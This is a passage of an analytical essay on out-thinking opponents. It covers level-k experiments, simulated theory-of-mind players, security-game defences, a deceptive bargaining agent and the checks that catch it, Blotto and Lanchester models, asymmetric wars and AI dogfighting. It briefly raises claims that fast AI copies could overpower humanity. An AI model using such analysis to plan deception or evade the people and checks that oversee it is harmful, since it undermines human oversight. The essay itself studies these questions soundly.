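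The researchers also changed the payoffs in a guessing game so that one choice was best whatever the opponent did. Hardly anyone chose it, and the overall pattern of guesses barely changed. People who were choosing the best response to what they believed their opponent would do, whatever that belief was, would have switched to it. Georganas and colleagues concluded that people have many rules of thumb, including level-k reasoning, and that the form of the game affects which ones they use.

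Crawford objects that this experiment used much shorter instructions than his own and left out a test of whether people understood the game. Georganas and colleagues agree that these differences probably explain why their subjects matched the theory less often, but they suspect that Crawford's longer preparation prompts people to think in best responses. Either way, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to predict a particular opponent. A real guard has taken no such test, though she may know her building far better than a student knows a game he has just read about.

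Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta (2016) treat depth of reasoning as something people choose. In their theory, a player takes another step when it seems worth the mental effort, and also considers how much effort the opponent is likely to make. Someone able to take four steps may therefore stop at two against an apparent beginner, and go further if the stakes rise. By Crawford's account, the theory's predictions generally fit both earlier results and Alaoui and Penta's own experiments. Camerer and colleagues had found a hint that stakes matter in one guessing game, where estimates of τ were about twice as high when the stakes were four times larger, although only 14 people played for the higher amount.

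Friedenberg and colleagues looked again at Kneeland's results and reached a similar conclusion. They distinguish how far people can reason from how far people trust others to be rational, and they estimate that nearly half of the subjects Kneeland had placed at one or two steps could reason further.

The largest changes in depth come from the Mod game, the relative of rock-paper-scissors that de Weerd and colleagues simulated. Players pick a number from 1 to 24 and score by choosing exactly one more than the opponent, with 1 counting as one more than 24. In *Training the Use of Theory of Mind Using Artificial Agents*, Veltman, de Weerd and Verbrugge (2019) had people play it repeatedly against software that used different orders of theory of mind. Players adjusted to their opponent, and those who knew they were facing second-order or third-order software appeared to use up to fourth-order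 reasoning and scored better for it. The study inferred these orders by fitting models to the players' choices, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Unlike players of the 11–20 game, these players had many rounds, feedback and a reason to think hard. People probably reason three steps ahead by default in an unfamiliar game, and they can go further with practice against a strong opponent.

### Do levels explain anything?

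Critics of level-k theory argue that researchers can fit levels to almost any data after the fact. In the 11–20 game, every possible request matches some level, so a student who picks 14 at random looks like a sixth-level thinker. Arad and Rubinstein object more broadly to the usual procedure, in which economists assume a level 0 and then find the mixture of levels that best fits the results. A choice may match level 2 even though the person arrived at it in a completely different way.

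Other evidence about how people think gives the theory partial support. Burchardi and Penczynski had people play in teams of two and recorded the messages they sent to persuade each other. In the guessing game, more than half of the players reasoned from a naive starting point, usually random choice, though this varied between players. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker asked people to state what they expected their opponents to do. Most expected level-1 behaviour but then made a level-1 choice themselves, when the best response would have been a level-2 choice. People can evidently have a reasonable model of an opponent and fail to act on it.

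Hide-and-seek has been harder to explain. A hider puts a treasure in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and a seeker opens one. In equilibrium, both choose each box a quarter of the time. Real hiders favour the third box, and real seekers favour it even more, so hiders lose more often than they would by choosing at random. Assuming that level-0 players choose at random doesn't explain this, because all four boxes would then be equally good for a level-1 player. Crawford and Iriberri (2007) proposed that level-0 players go for boxes that stand out, and that the third box stands out least because it has a common label and isn't at an end.

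Wolff checked that assumption in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*. When he asked 405 people to click on a box, 38% chose B, nearly as many (35%) chose the third box, 21% chose the first and 6% chose the last. Once Wolff put measured values into the model, it no longer explained how people play. He could repair it by assuming that players who see no difference between boxes pick the one that stands out, but the repaired model failed in another game with the same boxes, in which players want to avoid choosing the same one. The level-k account of hide-and-seek seems to have worked because researchers were free to choose level 0.

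Level-k theory also describes only how people play at first. Camerer and colleagues note that when the same group plays the guessing game several times, the average guess moves close to 0. Defenders of level-k theory accept this and offer the theory as an account of first responses, which are all anyone has in a situation without precedent. But Crawford and colleagues mention results by Rey-Biel suggesting that equilibrium may predict first responses better than level-k theory does in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, which would include the door game.

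Researchers have recently tried to predict choices directly and then work out what reasoning would produce them. Fudenberg and Liang applied machine learning to small matrix games, in which each player picks a row or column of a payoff table, and Crawford counts their results as support for some form of level-k model. Zhu, Peterson, Enke and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 such games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted people's play better than the leading theories, including level-k models. When the researchers simplified the network to interpret it, they found that people's ability to best-respond and their reasoning about others both depended on the game's complexity. This may explain why estimates of depth vary so much between experiments. The network's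 accuracy also means that someone with enough records of similar games can predict first moves fairly well without determining how many steps ahead people reason.

### Individuals and institutions

None of these experiments tested an institution defending itself. The subjects were mostly individuals who knew the rules, played for small sums and could only choose from a list of options. A police force or an army has months to think, can employ specialists and can create new options.

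Crawford and colleagues cite an experiment by Sutter and colleagues in which teams of three produced much the same results as individuals, so working in a small group doesn't automatically make people reason more deeply. Seniority may not help either, since the chief executives in Camerer and colleagues' data looked no more sophisticated than the eighty-year-olds. But the portfolio managers and game theorists did much better, and an institution can choose who does its thinking. It can also hire someone to try to break in, which may expose a weakness that no amount of reasoning about an intruder's beliefs would have found.

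The nearest field evidence concerns firms. Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) used a cognitive hierarchy model to estimate how well managers anticipated competitors when choosing which American local telephone markets to enter after deregulation. Experienced and better-educated managers were better at this, and the average level of this ability rose after weaker firms left the market. However, these firms were competing for customers, not trying to stop an adversary.

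Institutions can also behave less thoughtfully than any of their members. A night guard may cover door A because a manual written ten years ago requires it. An intruder who assumes she is using three levels of reasoning will go to the wrong door, but one who has read the manual will know to avoid door A.

The laboratory results therefore suggest only that someone facing an unfamiliar contest for the first time will probably reason no more than three steps ahead, which helps an attacker who can win with a single move against a few people. In a longer contest, the defenders can learn from his moves, as players of the guessing game and the Mod game did, and his estimate of how many steps ahead they reason becomes outdated.

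## How much is gained by out-thinking an opponent by one more step?

Predicting the guard is worth only what it adds to the 0.75 a night that the intruder can secure without it. If he thinks she will be at door A with probability *q*:

gain from modelling = payoff of the best response − guaranteed value = max[3(1 − *q*), *q*] − 0.75

An intruder who knows the guard will be at A enters B and earns 1, a gain of 0.25. If he knows she will be at B, he enters A and gains 2.25. If she follows her own safe strategy, *q* is three quarters and modelling her gains him nothing.

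The formula applies only when his prediction is right. If he enters the door she is covering, he earns nothing, whereas safe play earns 0.75, so he should enter door B only if he is more than 75% sure that she is at A.

### How deep should the intruder go?

When level-0 players pick doors at random, a level-1 guard covers A, so a level-2 intruder enters B and earns 1. A level-4 intruder thinks that she has reasoned three steps ahead and will be at B, so he enters A, finds her there and earns 0. The table gives the intruder's payoff for each combination:

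| | Guard at random | Level-1 or level-2 guard (at A) | Level-3 or level-4 guard (at B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 or level-4 intruder (enters A) | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Level-2 or level-3 intruder (enters B) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe strategy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

This suggests that a player should think one step further than the opponent, not as deeply as possible. The level-4 intruder thinks much further ahead than the level-1 intruder but picks the same door. A level-1 intruder takes 3 from a level-3 guard, who would have done better to think less. But the rule is only approximate. A level-3 intruder is two steps ahead of a level-1 guard and still picks the right door, because with two doors many wrong theories lead to the right answer.

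An intruder who knows nothing about the guard could rely on how deeply people usually reason, which is about 1.5 steps on average. If guards' levels follow a Poisson distribution with that average, 71% of guards will be at A under level-k theory. That is slightly too few to make B the better door, so the intruder should enter A, where he averages 0.86. In the cognitive hierarchy model, guards respond to a mixture of lower levels, and every guard above level 0 covers A. With the same distribution, 89% of guards will be at A, so the intruder should enter B, where he averages 0.89.

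People take the same number of steps under both theories here, but the theories imply opposite choices of door for him. He gains 0.11 or 0.14 a night by choosing the right theory. If he follows level-k theory when the cognitive hierarchy is correct, he averages 0.33, less than half of what he would get from safe play. If he makes the opposite mistake, he loses only 0.04.

### Simulated players of different orders

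Someone who meets the same opponent many times doesn't have to choose a depth in advance. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated players with different orders of theory of mind and had them compete repeatedly in four zero-sum games:

- Rock-paper-scissors.
- Elemental rock-paper-scissors, which has five options, each beaten by exactly one other.
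- Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, which also has five options, but each beats two others and loses to two.
- Limited Bidding, in which both players hold tokens numbered 1 to 5 and play one in each of five rounds. The higher token wins the round, and nobody can use a token twice.

In all four games, a player who chooses at random averages zero whatever the opponent does, so a player's average score is how much it gains from modelling the opponent.

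The orders work much as they did in the door game. If the opponent has mostly played paper, a zero-order player plays scissors. A second-order player expects her to anticipate scissors and play rock, so he plays paper. A first-order player looks at his own most frequent move, expects her to play whatever beats it, and plays the move that beats hers.

Higher-order players also keep the simpler predictions, and they track how well each order has been doing. Each order above zero has a confidence between 0 and 1, which starts at 0. If *s* is the player's learning speed, meaning the weight he gives to the latest round, the update is:

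- after a correct prediction, new confidence = *s* + (1 − *s*) × old confidence
- after a wrong prediction, new confidence = (1 − *s*) × old confidence

With a learning speed of 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.96 after a correct prediction and falls to 0.36 after a wrong one. A player becomes more confident in a higher order of theory of mind only when that order's prediction was right and those of the lower orders were wrong. A second-order player who finds that first-order predictions work will therefore begin to play like a first-order player.

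The researchers varied both players' learning speeds and ran millions of games. The table shows how players did against opponents one order below them:

| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| First order against zero order | Ahead if his learning speed is above 0.1; wins almost every round when both learn fast | Ahead if his learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Second against first | Ahead, by slightly less | Ahead if his learning speed is above 0.12; average score 0.13 lower than in the match above, on a scale from −1 to 1 |
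| Third against second | Slightly ahead, but behind in some cases | Barely ahead; scores above 0.1 only if the opponent never learns |
| Fourth against third | The faster learner wins | No advantage |

The first two orders of theory of mind were clearly useful, but the third added little and the fourth added almost nothing. The pattern was much the same in the five-option games, so the number of options didn't explain it.

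De Weerd and colleagues attribute the third-order player's weak results to her opponent's reaction. When she gets ahead of a second-order player, all of her predictions begin to fail, so she loses confidence in them and goes back to playing like a zero-order player. Her opponent adjusts, her predictions start working again, and she changes once more. These constant changes of strategy make her hard to predict, even though she doesn't understand what her opponent is doing.

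These simulations support only part of the one-step rule. Players more than one order above their opponents did about as well as those exactly one order above, probably because they could fall back on simpler predictions. Deeper reasoning hurts the level-4 intruder because he has to commit to one theory of the guard and cannot correct it. With feedback, the ability to reason beyond the second order neither helps nor hurts much.

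The set-up probably overstates the advantage of theory of mind, because the simulated players always chose whatever looked best to them, which made them predictable. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, where two replies can be equally good, a first-order player facing the fastest learners guessed wrong about half the time. An opponent who sometimes chose a slightly worse option might be even harder to exploit. In further experiments, remembering more of the opponent's past moves seemed to help more than theory of mind in simple games such as rock-paper-scissors, but in Limited Bidding theory of mind had benefits that memory could not replace.

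### Security games with human attackers

Simulated players don't make human mistakes. Researchers have studied those mistakes in security games, where it is the defender who needs a model of the attacker. The defender spreads a few guards over many targets, and the attacker, who knows the odds of meeting a guard at each target, picks one. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on such games to schedule its checkpoints.

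Game theorists usually assume that the attacker picks the best target. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey, describes a common alternative called quantal response, in which attackers make mistakes but make costly ones less often:

probability of attacking target *t* is proportional to e^(λ × expected payoff at *t*)

When λ is 0, the attacker picks at random. As λ grows, his choices approach the best one. A method called BRQR computes the guards' odds that do best against such an attacker.

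In the door game with λ = 1, a guard using BRQR would cover A on 88% of nights instead of 75%. Door A would then be worth only 0.36 to the intruder and door B 0.88. If her model of him is right, he would still try A on 37% of nights, and his average would fall from 0.75 to 0.69, saving her 0.06 a night. If he made no mistakes, he would go to B every night and average 0.88, so she would lose 0.13 more a night than if she had covered A on 75% of nights.

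SUQR, a later model, replaces the expected payoff with a weighted sum of what attackers can see, such as the chance of meeting a guard, the reward for success and the penalty for failure. Researchers estimate the weights from people's choices. MATCH, a robust method, limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker doesn't make his best choice, without modelling human errors. This limit is useful because attackers and defenders often value targets differently, so an attacker's mistake can hurt the defender. For example, a burglar who breaks into an archive by mistake may do more damage than if he had broken into the vault. The limit would be pointless in the door game, where the intruder's mistakes can only help the guard.

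Pita and colleagues (2010) tested six ways of placing guards, including the safe strategy, maximin, on 218 people who played 2,960 games as attackers. The best method allowed for both people's distorted view of probabilities and their imprecise choices, and its advantage was statistically significant. MATCH later beat BRQR, even when BRQR had plenty of data to learn from, and the survey calls MATCH the best algorithm up to 2013. That year, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues had 547 people play 11,102 games and found that a defence based on SUQR did significantly better than MATCH. They also tested security experts, who chose more rationally than online workers. Against the experts, SUQR still beat a defence that assumed perfect attackers and, to a lesser extent, MATCH.

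These results suggest that a crude model of people can do worse than a robust method without one, while a better model can beat both. SUQR improved on BRQR by describing more accurately how people weigh up a target, not by reasoning more deeply. Neither model includes what the attacker thinks about the defender's thoughts. However, the attackers in these games knew the odds that each target was guarded, so they had little reason to guess what the defender was thinking. Deeper models might help more in a contest where both sides hide their plans.

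### What deeper models cost

The interactive POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard way to represent a full nested model. An ordinary POMDP describes one player who is unsure about the state of the world and updates its beliefs as it observes more. In the interactive version, the player is also unsure about the opponent's type, meaning her goals and beliefs. She has beliefs about the intruder's type, which includes his beliefs about her, and so on down to a player who doesn't model anyone. The intruder must update all of these beliefs after every move.

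The number of models grows exponentially with each level, and planning ahead adds more computation. A twelve-round bargaining game with eleven possible offers and two possible replies has 22^12 possible histories, or about 13 million billion, and each could leave the players with different beliefs about each other. Programs therefore consider only a sample of the possible futures.

Faster computers would help with that, but not with errors in the model. Suppose that each step of "she thinks that he thinks" has a 10% chance of going wrong, and that two mistakes cancel out because there are only two doors. A one-step prediction is right 90% of the time, but a four-step prediction is right only 70%, which is below the 75% the intruder needs to justify entering door B.

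Reasoning too deeply about an opponent can also make a player suspect plots that don't exist. In *Between prudence and paranoia*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues simulated players who reasoned about each other to different depths. Deep reasoning produced successful deception and reasonable scepticism when it suited the situation, but players whose theory of mind was too sophisticated became paranoid and lost trust and reward.

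### Safe exploitation

An intruder who half trusts his model of the guard can mix the strategy it recommends with the safe one, which is to enter A one night in four. If he expects the guard at A, he can enter A one night in eight. He then averages 0.875 if he is right, but only 0.375 if she is always at B. The safe strategy averages 0.75 in both cases, so he risks losing three times as much as he hopes to gain.

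Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) looked for ways to exploit an opponent without giving up the guaranteed value. One of their methods lets a player risk only what he has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. Suppose again that the guard sometimes sleeps and leaves both doors uncovered. On such a night the safe strategy averages 1.5, or 0.75 more than the guaranteed value. The intruder can risk that surplus the next night by acting on any prediction he likes, because the worst he can do is earn nothing. Even if the guard was only feigning sleep to lure him to a door, he still averages the guaranteed 0.75 over the two nights.

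But in the original door game, he never builds up a surplus. The safe strategy earns him 0.75 whether the guard is at A or B, so while he plays it, he gains nothing extra even from a guard who never moves. To profit from her habit, he has to give up his guarantee for at least one night. Safe exploitation therefore works against opponents who make outright mistakes, but not against those who are only predictable.

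### Is the shallower player helpless?

In these recursive models, a player can't correctly model someone who reasons more deeply than she does, because she would have to represent a mind that already contains a full model of her own. *ℵ-IPOMDP*, by Nitay Alon and colleagues, shows how a deeper player can exploit this, and how a shallower one can resist without reasoning any more deeply.

The researchers simulated a sender and a receiver who bargain over one unit of money in each of twelve rounds. The sender offers a share, and if the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. The receiver assumes that the sender doesn't model her and is one of three types. One type makes random offers, another wants to keep at least 10% of the money, and the third wants to keep at least 50%. She rejects low offers from the two self-interested types to get higher ones later. Rejecting a random sender's offer wouldn't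 affect the next one, so she accepts any offer if she thinks the sender is random.

A sender that reasons more deeply pretends to make random offers. It opens with a generous offer, which a self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver concludes that its offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. Because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, the receiver never sees one that contradicts her conclusion. On average, the sender keeps 40% to 70% more than she expects, depending on how much it wants.

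The researchers then gave the receiver two checks on whether the sender's behaviour fits any type she knows. The first uses the file-compression program gzip. A long run of similar low offers compresses more than random offers would, so she compares how much the real sequence compresses with how much 200 simulated ones do. The second compares her total earnings with what she should have earned by then. If no known type passes both checks, she concludes that she is facing someone she can't model and rejects every offer from then on. This costs her money too, but it makes deception less profitable for the sender.

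The checks cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%, even though the sender knew exactly how they worked. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to make more varied and more generous offers to avoid triggering the checks. Against the sender that wanted only 10%, the best settings doubled the receiver's earnings from 0.1 a round, which the researchers treat as a dupe's payoff. Against the greedier sender, most settings reduced the sender's earnings without increasing the receiver's, leaving both with very little.

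The receiver also punished innocent senders. With the most lenient settings, her average against a sender who really was random fell from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4, and with strict settings a false alarm was almost certain. No one setting was best against every sender. The researchers expect the checks to work against deeper deceivers, but they tested only a sender one step deeper than the receiver. An erratic opponent would also be harder to catch.

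In zero-sum games, the shallower player can respond better to an alarm, by switching to her safe strategy. In a second game, one player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the other has to infer it from the first player's moves. According to *ℵ-IPOMDP*, when the less informed player becomes suspicious and switches to minimax, both players get 0.

The guard can do the same. Suppose she always covers A because she expects an intruder to choose at random, and a level-2 intruder goes to B every night. A random intruder would go to B five nights in a row only about 3% of the time, so by then she has good reason to think her theory is wrong, even without working out what he is thinking. If she then covers A three nights in four, he is back to 0.75 a night, and his extra step of reasoning has gained him a total of 1.25 over the five nights. He could delay her suspicion by sometimes visiting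 A, but if he goes there as often as a random intruder would, he averages only 0.5 a night. Noticing the pattern doesn't help her, however, if he needs only one successful night.

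## When do greater resources or speed decide the outcome by themselves?

An intruder who brings a partner doesn't have to predict the guard. They try both doors at once and she can stop only one of them, so they take at least 1 every night. If she hires a second guard and they cover both doors, a lone intruder gets nothing, however well he understands them. One extra person is enough in each case because there are only two doors. With more places to attack or defend, the stronger side needs a larger advantage before it can do without predicting its opponent.

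### How large an advantage makes prediction useless?

In the Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and a tie goes to the stronger side. The mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) lists cybersecurity, elections and advertising among the game's later uses.

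Suppose one side has 800 soldiers, the other has 100, and they fight on eight battlefields. The stronger side can send 100 soldiers to each battlefield. The weaker side can't send more than 100 to any battlefield, so it can't win any of them, and neither side would gain by predicting the other. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) describes the game as trivial once the stronger side has *n* times its rival's forces on *n* battlefields.

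With 790 soldiers, the stronger side has to leave at least one of the eight battlefields with fewer than 100. If it leaves only one, a rival who sends everyone to a random battlefield has a one in eight chance of picking the under-defended one, and so wins an average of one sixty-fourth of the battlefields. A rival who could predict which one it was would win one eighth of the battlefields every time.

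Mathematicians took decades to solve the game for unequal forces on more than two battlefields. The economist Brian Roberson published the equilibrium payoffs in 2006. If *r* is the weaker side's forces divided by the stronger side's, the weaker side wins this share of the battlefields on average:

- *r*/2, if *r* is above 2/*n*
- 2/*n* − 2/(*n*²*r*), if *r* is between 1/(*n* − 1) and 2/*n*
- from 1/*n*² to 2/*n*², if *r* is between 1/*n* and 1/(*n* − 1)
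- nothing, if *r* is 1/*n* or less

The second formula comes from Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, where he corrected his original result. For eight battlefields, the shares are:

| Stronger side's forces, as a multiple of the weaker side's | 1 | 1.67 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7.9 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker side's share of battlefields | 50% | 30% | 25% | 12.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0 |

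If the stronger side knew exactly where its rival's soldiers would go, it could match them everywhere and win every battlefield. Prediction could therefore add at most the share of battlefields that the weaker side would otherwise win. This share is large when the forces are nearly equal and very small at seven to one.

Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011), in *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, tested the 1.67 ratio on 128 students. The weaker player divided 120 tokens among eight boxes, and the stronger player divided 200. In equilibrium, the stronger player puts anything from 0 to 50 tokens in each box, with every amount equally likely. The weaker player leaves any given box empty 40% of the time and otherwise chooses an amount in the same way. Each player is equally likely to win a box when the weaker player puts tokens in it, so the weaker player wins half of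 60%, or 30%, of the boxes on average.

The students' actual shares were 29% and 71%. Weaker players often abandoned some boxes at random, as the theory predicts. Players who met the same opponent every round repeated their earlier choices less than those whose opponents changed. The repetition disappeared among weaker players who kept one opponent, who had the most to lose from being predictable.

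Chowdhury and colleagues also tried a version in which a player's chance of winning a box equals their share of the tokens in it. Both players then do best by dividing their tokens evenly, so neither gains by hiding their plan. However, the weaker player can still win boxes by luck. A player with eight times as many tokens as their opponent would still lose one box in nine on average.

The threshold also depends on what each side has to achieve. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who must hold every target against an attacker who needs only one, as when a single weakness lets a hacker into a network. In their model, either side may exceed its budget on some occasions as long as it keeps to it on average. With eight targets and equal budgets, the defender holds them all only 6% of the time. The defender needs eight times the attacker's budget to raise this to 50%, and eighty times to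 reach 95%. No advantage guarantees that the defender will hold every target, because the attacker can save up for one large strike.

All of these figures are for a fixed number of battlefields, but a side that is losing on eight has an obvious reason to open a ninth.

### Lanchester's square law

Blotto's rule that the larger force wins leaves out how many soldiers survive. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, and M. Osipov, in Russia, independently worked out equations for this during the First World War. Suppose every soldier can aim at any enemy soldier. Each side's losses then depend on how many people are shooting at it. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of soldiers, and α and β measure how effective each side's soldiers are:

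d*A*/d*t* = −β*B* and d*B*/d*t* = −α*A*

It follows that α*A*² − β*B*² stays the same throughout the battle. If 1,000 soldiers meet 500 of equal quality and fight until one side is gone, the larger side has √(1,000² − 500²), or about 866, soldiers left and has lost about 134.

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each soldier times the square of the number of soldiers, so an army half the size of its opponent needs soldiers four times as effective to match it. Chess players measure a similar trade-off between skill and material when the stronger player starts without one of their pieces. The law also shows why commanders try to fight a divided enemy. Two equally effective armies of 1,000 would destroy each other, but if one arrives in two separate groups of 500, the other can defeat each group in turn and have about 707 soldiers left.

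Lanchester's equations leave out the soldiers' choices. He assumed that everyone is within range, that survivors immediately switch to new targets, and that nobody hides, retreats, surrenders or sends for help. An opponent who does any of these things can change the result. If both sides hide and fire blindly into an area, each side's losses depend on its own numbers as well as the number of enemies shooting, so 1,000 soldiers who defeat 500 have 500 survivors instead of 866. In 1962 Seymour Deitchman combined the two cases to model an ambush, in which hidden guerrillas aim at exposed soldiers who can only fire back blindly. In his model, a small force can defeat a much larger one.

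The square law's record in real battles is mixed. J. H. Engel reported in 1954 that it closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, though he had no daily figures for the Japanese. The island suited the law unusually well, since the defenders couldn't retreat or receive reinforcements. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) used detailed daily records from both sides in the Second World War battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. With suitable coefficients, the standard Lanchester laws all fitted about equally well, but none fitted particularly well. Military analysts still use modified versions in simulations, but the law is more useful for explaining why numbers can matter than for estimating how much they mattered in a particular battle.

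### How armies use their forces

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces explains outcomes better than the size of those forces does. He found that common measures of national strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. He gave more weight to a set of methods he called the modern system, in which soldiers disperse, use cover, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Defenders also spread their positions over a deep area and keep reserves behind them.

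One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British forces with far more tanks and aircraft failed to break through a deep German defence in Normandy. In March 1918, German attackers with a smaller advantage broke through British lines that were poorly prepared for defence in depth. He studied only three battles or campaigns in detail, and it is hard to judge how skilfully an army fought without being influenced by whether it won.

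If he is right, material superiority is often not enough, but the stronger side may still not need to model the enemy's thoughts. Taking cover and keeping reserves help against almost any opponent with modern weapons. An army can learn to do both without knowing whom it will fight, just as the poker programs learned safe strategies without knowing their opponents.

### How often do much stronger states lose?

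Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found that the weaker side won nearly 30% of wars fought since 1800 against an opponent at least ten times as strong. He measured strength by multiplying a state's population by its armed forces. Because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, he halved the stronger side's strength and included only wars in which it still had at least a fivefold advantage. By contrast, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz thought that even the most talented general would struggle to beat an enemy with twice his strength.

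The weaker side has won more often over time. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), a summary of the book that Arreguín-Toft later published, gives these figures:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft argues that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by defeating its army. An indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight. Guerrillas do this by avoiding open battle and inflicting losses over a long period, and a stronger side may do it by attacking civilians. When both sides choose the same kind of strategy, the weaker side has no protection from its rival's greater strength. When they choose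 different kinds, the war tends to drag on, which favours the weaker side. Strong states won about three quarters of the wars in which both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won more than 60% of those in which they used different kinds.

The comparison doesn't prove that changing strategy caused the victories. Guerrillas need a safe place to retreat to, such as mountains or a friendly border area, and people who will feed and inform them. A weak state with both might have done better than average with any strategy. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) offered another explanation for the trend. In a study of 286 insurgencies, they found that mechanised armies lost more often, and suggested that soldiers in vehicles have less contact with local people and so learn less about who the rebels are.

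The coding is also open to question. Measuring strength as population multiplied by soldiers ignores wealth and technology. Arreguín-Toft treats the stronger side as the attacker, although he acknowledges that weaker states started some of the wars. He also admits that bombing industry and infrastructure is hard to classify. Strategies can also change during a war. In the South African War, the Boers first fought the British directly, then turned to guerrilla warfare after losing their first capital in 1900.

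Deciding who won can be just as hard. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, described the book as explaining how the United States won in Afghanistan within a few months in 2002, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021. The last period includes only 43 wars, so changing one of the weaker side's victories to a defeat would remove its majority.

Even so, coding errors would have to be very common to overturn the finding that a tenfold advantage often fails. The stronger side sometimes failed because it had a poor model of its opponent. Arreguín-Toft notes that US strategists in the Vietnam War assumed North Vietnam would stop supporting the war in the South once its casualties reached a certain level. In 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, concluded that inflicting that many casualties would have amounted to virtual genocide.

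Arreguín-Toft thinks a state that can predict its enemy's strategy can greatly improve its chances of winning by choosing the right counter-strategy. But prediction alone may not help if the state's army is trained and equipped for another kind of war.

These wars are weaker evidence about an attacker with different aims. Andrew Mack, whose earlier theory Arreguín-Toft criticises, argued that strong states lose because their survival isn't at stake and their public or elites eventually give up the fight. Guerrilla warfare also leaves families and farms in the enemy's hands, so it relies on the enemy's restraint. The Boers kept fighting partly because they trusted the British to behave decently, but as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in British camps, and the British won. An attacker who needed nothing from the population and faced no pressure to stop would be much harder to outlast.

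### When speed makes an opponent passive

Speed is a separate advantage from size, although claims that many fast AI copies could overpower humanity combine the two. The best-known theory of speed in conflict comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who presented his ideas in military briefings from the 1970s onwards. He described fighting as a repeated cycle with four steps:

- Observe what is happening.
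- Orient, which means interpreting it in the light of experience and expectations.
- Decide what to do.
- Act, which changes the situation that both sides observe next.

A pilot who completes the cycle faster than his opponent has changed position before the opponent's reply takes effect, so the reply is aimed at a situation that no longer exists. If this happens repeatedly, the slower pilot falls further behind and may become confused or panic. If the faster pilot can finish before any reply takes effect, the opponent is effectively a passive obstacle for that period, and what the opponent thinks about him makes no difference.

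Boyd drew partly on the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots did well against MiG-15s that could outclimb them. The F-86 gave its pilot a better view and could switch manoeuvres more quickly. But American pilots were also better trained than many of their opponents, so it is hard to say how much the aircraft contributed. Boyd didn't think speed was enough. He considered orientation the most important step and recommended deception to mislead the enemy, which requires some idea of what the enemy expects.

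A robot hand built at the University of Tokyo in 2012 is a clearer case of speed replacing prediction. It wins every round of rock-paper-scissors because a high-speed camera recognises the shape of the person's hand in about a millisecond, and the robot forms the winning shape before the person has time to change. De Weerd and colleagues' simulated players needed theory of mind to gain an advantage in this game, but the robot gains a larger one without any model of what people tend to play. However, it is playing a different game, in which the person moves first. Its speed would be useless if both players had to write down their choices beforehand.

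Speed changes the door game in the same way, because an intruder fast enough to wait and see where the guard stands makes the guard move first. If the guard knows this, she will stay at door A, and the intruder will take 1 a night instead of 0.75. If she doesn't know it and still covers A three nights in four, she will lose an average of 1.5 a night. If the guard is faster and can see which door the intruder is approaching, he gets nothing.

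### The AlphaDogfight trials and later tests

In August 2020 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight trials. A program from Heron Systems, a small American company, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights with guns. The pilot changed his tactics in the last one and survived longer.

The trials didn't isolate the effect of speed, because the program had other advantages besides reaction time. It always had the exact positions of both aircraft, which no pilot can count on in a real fight, and it aimed very precisely. It also flew straight at its opponent while firing, which safety rules forbid in training because of the risk of collision. The program was in no danger of dying, so it had little reason to avoid such attacks. The result showed that a program could beat a skilled person at close range under favourable conditions.

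DARPA and the US Air Force then moved from simulations to a real aircraft, a modified F-16 called the X-62A. AI programs controlled it during 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with safety pilots on board. In 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within about 2,000 feet of it. The flights are evidence that a program can fly such manoeuvres safely, but not that it flies them better than people do, because the Air Force didn't announce who won.

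In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, in a Gripen E fighter. The flights involved combat beyond visual range, where pilots depend on sensors and missiles and have more time to hide their intentions, so quick reactions probably matter less than in a dogfight.

### What limits speed

Thinking faster doesn't make the rest of a plan faster. Suppose a burglar spends 10 seconds looking and deciding, and 50 seconds walking to the door and forcing the lock. If he could think a thousand times faster, the burglary would still take about 50 seconds, and a guard who needs 40 seconds to notice him and cross the building would still arrive in time.

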